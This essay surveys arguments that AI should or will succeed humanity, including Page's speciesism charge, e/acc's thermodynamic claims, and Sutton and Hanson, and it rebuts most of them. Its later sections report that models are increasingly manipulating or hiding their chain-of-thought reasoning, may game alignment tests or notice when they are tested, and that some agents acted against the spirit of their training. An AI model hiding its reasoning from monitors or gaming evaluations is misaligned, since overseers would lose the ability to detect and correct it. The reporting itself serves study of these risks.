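Richard Ryder, a British psychologist, coined the word "speciesism" in 1970 in a leaflet about the treatment of animals, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). It means giving a being more or less moral weight merely because of its species. Singer compared it to racism. He argued that people should give the same weight to the same interest, whoever has it, so a pig's pain matters as much as a baby's if the pain is equally bad. People can still treat pigs and humans differently under this principle, since pigs have no interest in learning to read.

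Page applied the idea to what minds are made of. According to Tegmark, he objected to treating some life forms as inferior just because they were silicon-based rather than carbon-based. If a digital mind had hopes and pains just like a person's, someone who cared less about its pain because it ran on a chip would be making the same kind of mistake as a racist.

That is a good argument, but only if digital minds have interests. Singer thought that a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things to have interests, which is why nobody wrongs a stone by kicking it. A superintelligence that felt nothing would have no interests either, so preferring humans to it would not be speciesist. Some philosophers would say that having goals is enough, which is an easier standard for AI to meet. It may be too easy, because a chess program has a goal of sorts and nobody is obliged to let it win.

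So a lot depends on what Page thought about consciousness, and the accounts differ. In Isaacson's account, Page asked why consciousness in a machine would be any less valuable than in a person, which fits Singer's argument well. At dinner with Tegmark, however, Page called the question of whether machines would necessarily be conscious a red herring. If he meant that consciousness doesn't matter, he was rejecting the premise that his charge against Musk needed. But he may only have meant that machines would obviously be conscious, or that the question was a distraction from more practical ones.

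Even if AIs are conscious, Singer's argument gives them and humans equal consideration, so it does not justify AIs replacing anyone. Singer wanted to protect pigs from humans, a much cleverer species, but Page used the same idea to favor AIs as the cleverer party.

Musk could also have replied that people can favour humanity without thinking that humans are worth more, just as parents feed their own children first without believing that other children matter less. And calling him a speciesist didn't answer his main question to Page, which was the factual one of whether digital minds would destroy everything people care about.

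Others seem to make the same accusation as Page. In the Wall Street Journal excerpts on Slashdot, the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier describes a feeling among AI researchers that people who favour humans have caught a "reprehensible mind virus". He also heard at AI conferences that having children makes people too committed to the human species.

### The will of the universe

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that favours the fastest possible technological growth and opposes restraints on AI. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022. Forbes later identified him as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and includes many people who worry about AI.

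The fullest early statement of the philosophy came that July, when Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, tried to derive it from thermodynamics. They begin with dissipative adaptation, an idea from the physicist Jeremy England. Matter with a steady supply of energy can rearrange itself in ways that absorb more of that energy and give it off as heat. The physics behind this relates the probability of a process to the probability of the same process running backwards:

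$$\frac{P(\text{forward})}{P(\text{reverse})} = e^{\Delta S/k}$$

Here $\Delta S$ is the entropy that the process produces, roughly a measure of how far it spreads energy out, and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces $10k$ of entropy is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely to run forwards as backwards. Beff Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into more entropy.

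The argument then extends this to life, intelligence and capitalism. Life copies itself because more living things use up free energy faster. Intelligence helps living things find resources more quickly than evolution can. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, so capitalism is a form of intelligence, which directs energy to whatever helps civilisation grow. On this view, people should help this process along, which in the *Notes* means following the "will of the universe" towards ever larger and smarter civilisations.

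The authors add a biological argument for free markets. They cite a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher. As they state it, average fitness in a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Suppose half of an economy is made up of firms growing by 10 per cent a year and the other half of firms that aren't growing. Average growth is 5 per cent, and it rises by about a quarter of a percentage point over the year as the faster firms become a larger share of the economy. If every firm grew by 5 per cent, the average would not change. The authors argue that regulation slows progress by reducing variety. They also think that planners can never know enough to steer anything as complicated as a civilisation. Sutton also opposes central control, though he puts much more weight on cooperation than on competition.

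The physics supports less than effective accelerationists want it to. The equation compares a process with its reverse, and does not show that one future is more likely than another. A forest fire is extremely hard to undo, but that does not make forest fires common. Thermodynamics also leaves open how fast things happen, which matters for a movement about acceleration. At ordinary pressures it favours diamond turning into graphite, but the change is far too slow to notice.

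The argument from variety has a problem, because an AI system that won the competition outright could end the variety that Beff Jezos and bayeslord prize. Someone who took Fisher's theorem seriously might therefore want strict anti-trust rules for AI, as Moravec did.

### From what physics favours to what is good

Even if the physics were right, it would not follow that people should help. The same is true of Sutton's stages of the universe. Philosophers have made this objection to arguments from nature at least since David Hume, who complained in the eighteenth century about writers who slide from what is to what ought to be. A reader commenting on the *Notes* made the same objection with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should feed younger living things. The doctor would be wrong to refuse even if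 his facts about nitrogen were right.

The *Notes* bridge the gap by changing a word. Early on, they say the universe favours turning free energy into entropy, but when they come to its "will", they say civilisations turn free energy into "utility". Entropy is a physical quantity that hardly anyone values for its own sake. Utility sounds worth having, but it does not appear in the equation.

They do have a partial reply, that a civilisation that tries to stand still will fail. This gives people who want civilisation to last a fair, practical reason to adapt, but no reason to be indifferent about who lives in it. The authors could also say that they value more intelligence in the universe and use physics to work out how to get it. That would be a respectable position, much like Sutton's, but its moral basis would be that value and not thermodynamics.

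Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* objects that this sort of determinism erases people's belief that they can shape the future. But the founders can't consistently be complete determinists, because wanting to speed things up assumes that people's actions affect the pace. If they do, other people can slow it down.

### Whether e/acc is for people

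Beff Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. Like Page, they think intelligence must leave biology behind to spread to the stars. They compare a preference for the human form to the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. The movement went further on its website, declaring "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure". Scott Alexander quotes that line in *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), where he answers both Page and e/acc.

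Effective accelerationists still care about consciousness. Verdon's defender in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* calls the accusation that they don't "literally entirely false", and the *Notes* speak of carrying the "light of consciousness" to new substrates. According to the *Notes*, consciousness should appear in any sufficiently advanced intelligence. They say not to worry about "zombies", meaning intelligent systems with no inner experience, because evolution would put these at a disadvantage. The *Notes* give no evidence for this, although their argument depends heavily on it. If a mind could do the same work without experience and use less energy, effective accelerationists' own principle would favour the zombie.

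Other people who adopted the label wanted something much more ordinary. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) quotes Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, as saying that e/acc is about technological optimism and "creating as much human abundance as possible". The blogger, who belonged to an older accelerationist scene, was amused and called e/acc "a centrist accelerationism".

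The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sided with Tan in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, which presents technology and markets as serving people. He lists Beff Jezos and bayeslord among his "patron saints", but he is not indifferent to biological humans and wants far more of them than there are now. World of Weird Things' *marc andreessen's i have a demand speech*, a hostile reading, reports that Andreessen calls the planet "dramatically underpopulated" and imagines more than 50 billion people across the solar system and beyond.

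The inhuman strand predates e/acc and has outlasted its first burst of publicity. The *Notes* credit the British philosopher Nick Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. In June 2026 the philosopher Vincent Lê explained Land's accelerationism in the magazine Aeon. Mind Matters' *There Is No Human Future, Dude… and That's Good!* (2026) described its subject as "a no-human future" rather than a transhuman one.

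For the moment, the two camps can campaign against the same laws. They also share some interests, and Mother Jones points out that Andreessen's firm has invested in dozens of AI companies. Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, thinks the philosophy is only a thin veneer on the industry's "same old impulses". That may be true of many people who put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles, but the two camps do disagree. If machines came to use energy better than people do, Andreessen's 50 billion humans would be competing with them for it, and what the *Notes* describe as the will of the universe would be on the machines' side.

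## Where the positions part, and what the evidence says

Almost everyone covered so far expects power to move from people to machines. They disagree about whether anyone could prevent this, and about most of the questions that matter if nobody can.

| | Can people avoid succession? | What makes a successor worth having? | What happens to living people? | Should people shape the machines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
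| Sutton | No | Being interesting, and designed instead of copied | Change should be voluntary, but the species has no guaranteed place | Shape their surroundings and leave them their own goals |
| Moravec | No, barring cataclysms | Carrying on human culture and seeing further | Retirement on robot taxes, or joining the machines | Yes, by building in laws and motives, though by 2026 he doubted this would work |
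| Schmidhuber | He treats it as the natural next step | Greater complexity | AIs mostly ignore them, or study and protect them | He says little, and trusts the machines' curiosity |
| Page, as reported | Paranoia could delay it | Being a mind, whatever it runs on | Merger with machines, or competition against them | No, leave digital minds free |
| Founders of e/acc | People can slow it, but societies that stand still fail | Using more energy, and being conscious | Biological humans get no special place | No, leave it to markets |

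### Can people avoid succession?

Sutton's argument that AI succession is inevitable starts from the premise that nobody can decide on behalf of humanity. That premise got a fair test in 2026, when some of the people building the most advanced AI asked everyone to slow down. In September Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped labs would slow down voluntarily until they had shared safety standards, and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved.

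Governments have done less. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Two weeks earlier, ten companies and six countries, not including the United States or China, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

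A company that slows down alone doesn't gain much time either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

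Competition makes restraint harder. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, noted that Pachocki's appeal for a slowdown came out on the day OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A Chinese commentator answered Pachocki in Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026) (roughly, "Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes must not scare us"), arguing that a country that is behind and slows down will never catch up, and that international standards would turn the leaders' advantage into law. The commentator also pointed out a real tension between Pachocki's appeal and his strongest reason for continuing, which is that defenders will need powerful AI against other people's AI. Someone who believes both that he must be the fastest and that everyone should slow down will probably act only on the first belief.

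So Sutton's premise describes 2026 well. His conclusion needs more support, because countries can agree to stop one thing without agreeing on how to run the world. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, during the Cold War, and it phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI would be harder to restrict, because those chemicals had substitutes and no country expected to gain a military advantage from them. Inspectors would also need something they could measure. Cotra points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that a model with good scores on alignment tests may just have learned to game them. A treaty could limit computing power instead, which is easier to measure.

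Even a treaty that held for decades wouldn't strictly refute Sutton, since he gives no dates and could say that it would eventually collapse. But "inevitable" would then mean little to anyone alive. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI maintains that its people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. As long as that is true, identifiable people could choose to stop.

Even if succession were certain, that wouldn't make it good. Everyone alive today will die, and nobody thinks this is a reason to stop treating the sick. Certainty would make it pointless to try to prevent succession altogether, but people could still affect when it happened and what form it took. If it happened in 2100 instead of 2030, most people alive today would have lived out their lives first.

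### What makes a successor worth having?

Scott Alexander's 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten compares two futures. In one, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember humans fondly, quarrel about politics and build monuments to the great robots of the past. In the other, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, and nothing in that future is conscious.

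The paperclip maker could be just as intelligent as the robots in the first story. It would even study physics to make paperclips more efficiently. So intelligence can't be what makes the first future better. If the most intelligent party wins an open competition, as Page reportedly expected, the winner could be the paperclip maker.

The problem with complexity, which Schmidhuber favours, is that random noise scores highest on one standard mathematical measure of it, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. By this measure, a file of random letters as long as Shakespeare's plays is more complex than the plays, because the plays contain patterns that shorten the program. Schmidhuber's own theory of curiosity handles this well, since it rewards agents for learning new patterns and noise has none to learn. He could say that a good future is one with a lot left to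 learn, but that would not rule out bad futures, since there is also a lot to learn from a plague.

Consciousness is a stronger consideration. Alexander thinks erasing it from the universe might be a total loss. He hopes anything smart enough to replace people would be conscious, but worries that consciousness may occur in only a few kinds of information processing. In humans it seems closely linked to brain waves, and today's AIs have nothing like them. No one has a test to settle the question. Consciousness isn't enough by itself, since a galaxy of conscious sadists would be worse than one full of paperclips.

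Alexander would also like a successor to consist of distinct individuals, and he isn't sure that millions of copies of one model would be more like a nation than a hive mind. He suspects that art may depend on having separate individuals, because if people make music largely to show off to one another, a mind with no rivals might not make any.

Sutton gives some reason for hope here, in a part of his conversation with Patel that wasn't about succession. He imagined an AI that sends a copy of itself to study Indonesia and then absorbs what the copy learned. The new material could contain viruses or hidden goals, he said, and "you can lose your mind this way". AIs that took the danger seriously would be careful about merging, so they might well remain individuals.

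Daniel Faggella, who interviews researchers about what would make a "worthy successor", doesn't think every powerful AI would qualify. In *AI After Us*, a podcast with Robert Wright (2026), he discussed the traits a successor should have and the kinds of succession to avoid. He thinks a successor should carry forward "potentia", which includes powers and kinds of value well beyond human ones. This standard doesn't assume that human happiness is the best thing possible, but it is hard to apply because people would have to judge whether a machine was achieving things they couldn't appreciate.

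The economist Robin Hanson thinks AIs will inherit much of what people value. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he uses "genes" for anything that shapes the behaviour of a person and their descendants, and says most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least 10,000 years. He argues that people are now giving AIs a taste for laughter, friendship, law and liberty, which AIs will tend to pass on to the AIs they build. He therefore counts AIs as descendants of humans, and says natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even very different ones. He compares people who fear AI to someone who would ban leaving Earth because space colonists might one day dominate it.

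Sutton made a related point to Patel when he said that children will go on developing values that seem strange to their parents and grandparents. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to make the values of 2026 permanent, since few people today would be grateful if that had been done with the values of the fourteenth century. But human values have changed only within limits. A medieval peasant and a modern programmer would both fear fire and grieve for a dead child, and an AI might do neither, however much it had read about them. People can also reject what natural selection favours, as they already do when they use contraception.

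Part of this disagreement is empirical. Hanson would have a strong case if AIs that learned from human culture kept acting on human values in situations nobody had trained them for.

### What happens to living people, and do they consent?

Sutton wants change to be voluntary. The human retirement Moravec describes comes closest to that, because voters would set its terms, at least on Earth and at first. Merger is voluntary for each person who chooses it. Open competition can proceed without anyone's agreement, just as a new supermarket can bankrupt a shopkeeper without his consent.

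Merging with AI may not be a realistic option, though. Scott Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that people have never merged with their tools, even when surgery would allow it, as with implanting a sword in someone's arm. Merging with an AI would mean rewiring so much of the brain that it might not be the same brain anymore. Alexander also doubts that merging would keep people competitive. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. By the time anyone knows how to merge, he expects AIs to do better without a human partner.

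Merger and replacement are also different aims, as Émile Torres (2026) stresses in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*. Torres, a critic of both, says that many people in Silicon Valley want to become the successors themselves, through enhancement or uploading, and strongly object to autonomous AIs taking their place. Torres's examples include Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has argued that people must merge with machines to survive. The difference matters for consent, because people can agree to their own transformation, and perhaps stop halfway, but nobody can agree to replacement on behalf of a species.

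Torres thinks ordinary humans would die out in either case, because they would be useless to their enhanced successors and would use up resources. The successors would have a real incentive to let this happen, but whether they acted on it would depend on what they valued, and most societies today look after frail old people at considerable expense. Torres's argument does show that ordinary humans would depend on the goodwill of the enhanced, which is worrying even if extinction is not certain.

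Alexander tests the question of consent by imagining an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams. He bets that even Page would side with the humans, and he doesn't think this would be speciesism, because people have rights to life, liberty and property whatever the merits of their attackers. He would be most willing to accept AIs that did not replace people by force.

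That rules out a massacre, but AIs could still buy people out. If AIs could pay more than people for land and electricity, people might lose both even if no one used force. Whether this counts as consent depends on how much choice the sellers had, and people already disagree about that in sales between humans.

Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes something closer to resignation. Three weeks after moving to San Francisco, she wrote about a developer at a large AI lab who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule everyone permanently. He told her that he would have preferred a different outcome, but that nobody could stop superintelligence now and that living under AI rule was still much better than everyone dying. Many people she met saw "handover", in which people live comfortably under an AI that decides where civilisation goes, as one of the better possibilities.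 These are one newcomer's conversations with unnamed people, so they don't measure opinion across the industry. They do show how believing superintelligence is inevitable can help to make it so, because a developer who thinks nobody can prevent it is unlikely to stop working on it.

Sutton's position differs from handover. Supporters of handover usually want to be confident that the AI is aligned before it takes charge, and some imagine a single godlike AI, which is about as centralised as an authority can be. According to Teslo, Alexander now favours letting such an AI choose its own direction if people are satisfied that it is fully aligned. Teslo asks how most of humanity would consent to this. A vote could not fully answer her, because people can usually withdraw their consent later, but might be unable to withdraw it from a superintelligence.

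### Should anyone shape the machines?

When Sutton suggested thinking of AIs as offspring, Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that people would be right to worry about handing over power if they learned that the next generation would be Nazis. Sutton then said that he was open to change because the present is pretty bad. Patel answered that even someone fed up with the tsar in 1900s Russia would have wanted to know what kind of change was coming before supporting it, since the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change.

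Sutton didn't really answer either example. He said most people have little influence over world events, and that humans should avoid a sense of entitlement and concentrate on their own lives. Someone can be modest about controlling the future for those reasons and still object to Nazis.

Sutton was more receptive when Patel turned to bringing up children. Patel said that parents shouldn't plan for a son to become president, but that they do try to make him honest and teach him to refuse harmful requests. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Patel thought not, and said that this doesn't stop parents from giving their children a good education. Sutton restated the idea as teaching general principles, added that he wanted change to be voluntary, and said "That's all good". This puts him closer to alignment researchers than his speeches suggest, since many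 of them would be delighted with an AI that was reliably honest.

Sutton's own field, reinforcement learning, also makes it hard to avoid shaping AIs. An agent needs a reward to aim for, and Sutton told Patel that without a goal "there's no sense of right or wrong or better or worse". Somebody has to choose that reward, or at least the process that produces it, so developers who refuse to think about an AI's values will still influence them, but less carefully.

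Developers already steer AI in other ways. Pachocki mentions that OpenAI could have made its models better at mathematical research, but prioritized automating AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, cites this against the claim that nobody can guide the path of AI. He would prefer AI that was better at mathematics or medicine and worse at improving itself. But he isn't very hopeful, because he thinks competition pushes labs in the opposite direction.

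AI is easier to steer when people understand it, and Sutton told Patel that designed intelligence is intelligence "that we do understand". Pachocki disagrees, at least about the systems OpenAI builds, and describes AI as "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, then study the result much as neuroscientists study a brain. They find small mechanisms but no full description of how the system behaves. Large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

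OpenAI's main way of checking its models has been to read their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out while working on a problem. If training rewards only the final result, a model has no direct incentive to keep a bad intention out of that reasoning. Pachocki reports that this check is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers often have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing their reasoning down.

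Pachocki also has some mixed evidence on Hanson's question of whether AIs keep human values in new situations. In an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, the agents respected a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. A child who is told not to hit his sister might similarly bite her instead, but his parents know roughly what else he might try, which is harder to know with an AI.

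Outside evaluators were not much more confident about Anthropic. Its *Risk Report* (2026) judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that claim for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do that much harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions.

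Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, and might realise more often than it believes that they are being tested. Part of its case also rests on how its earlier models behaved. That is sensible evidence, but it relies on new models resembling earlier ones and doesn't directly verify how the new ones work.

The commentator in Huxiu objected that a system can be hard to interpret without being uncontrollable, because people choose the data, the training objective and the optimiser, and can switch the system off. This is partly right, but choosing how a system is trained doesn't let people predict exactly what it will learn. The off switch is a better argument, though it works only while people can tell when to use it.

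Sutton could reply that Pachocki is describing language models, which Sutton considers a dead end. But Sutton also wants to build roughly the same kind of thing, a simple procedure run on a vast amount of computing power. His agents would be harder to check in one respect, because they would keep learning after release, so a reassuring test result from January might not hold in June.

A theory that let researchers predict how a trained system would act in unfamiliar situations would do a lot to support Sutton's position. Pachocki thinks it unlikely that anyone will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Until then, trained models fit poorly into Sutton's age of design. He calls something a replicator if it gets copied without anyone understanding it, and a company does this when it copies a trained model onto thousands of computers.
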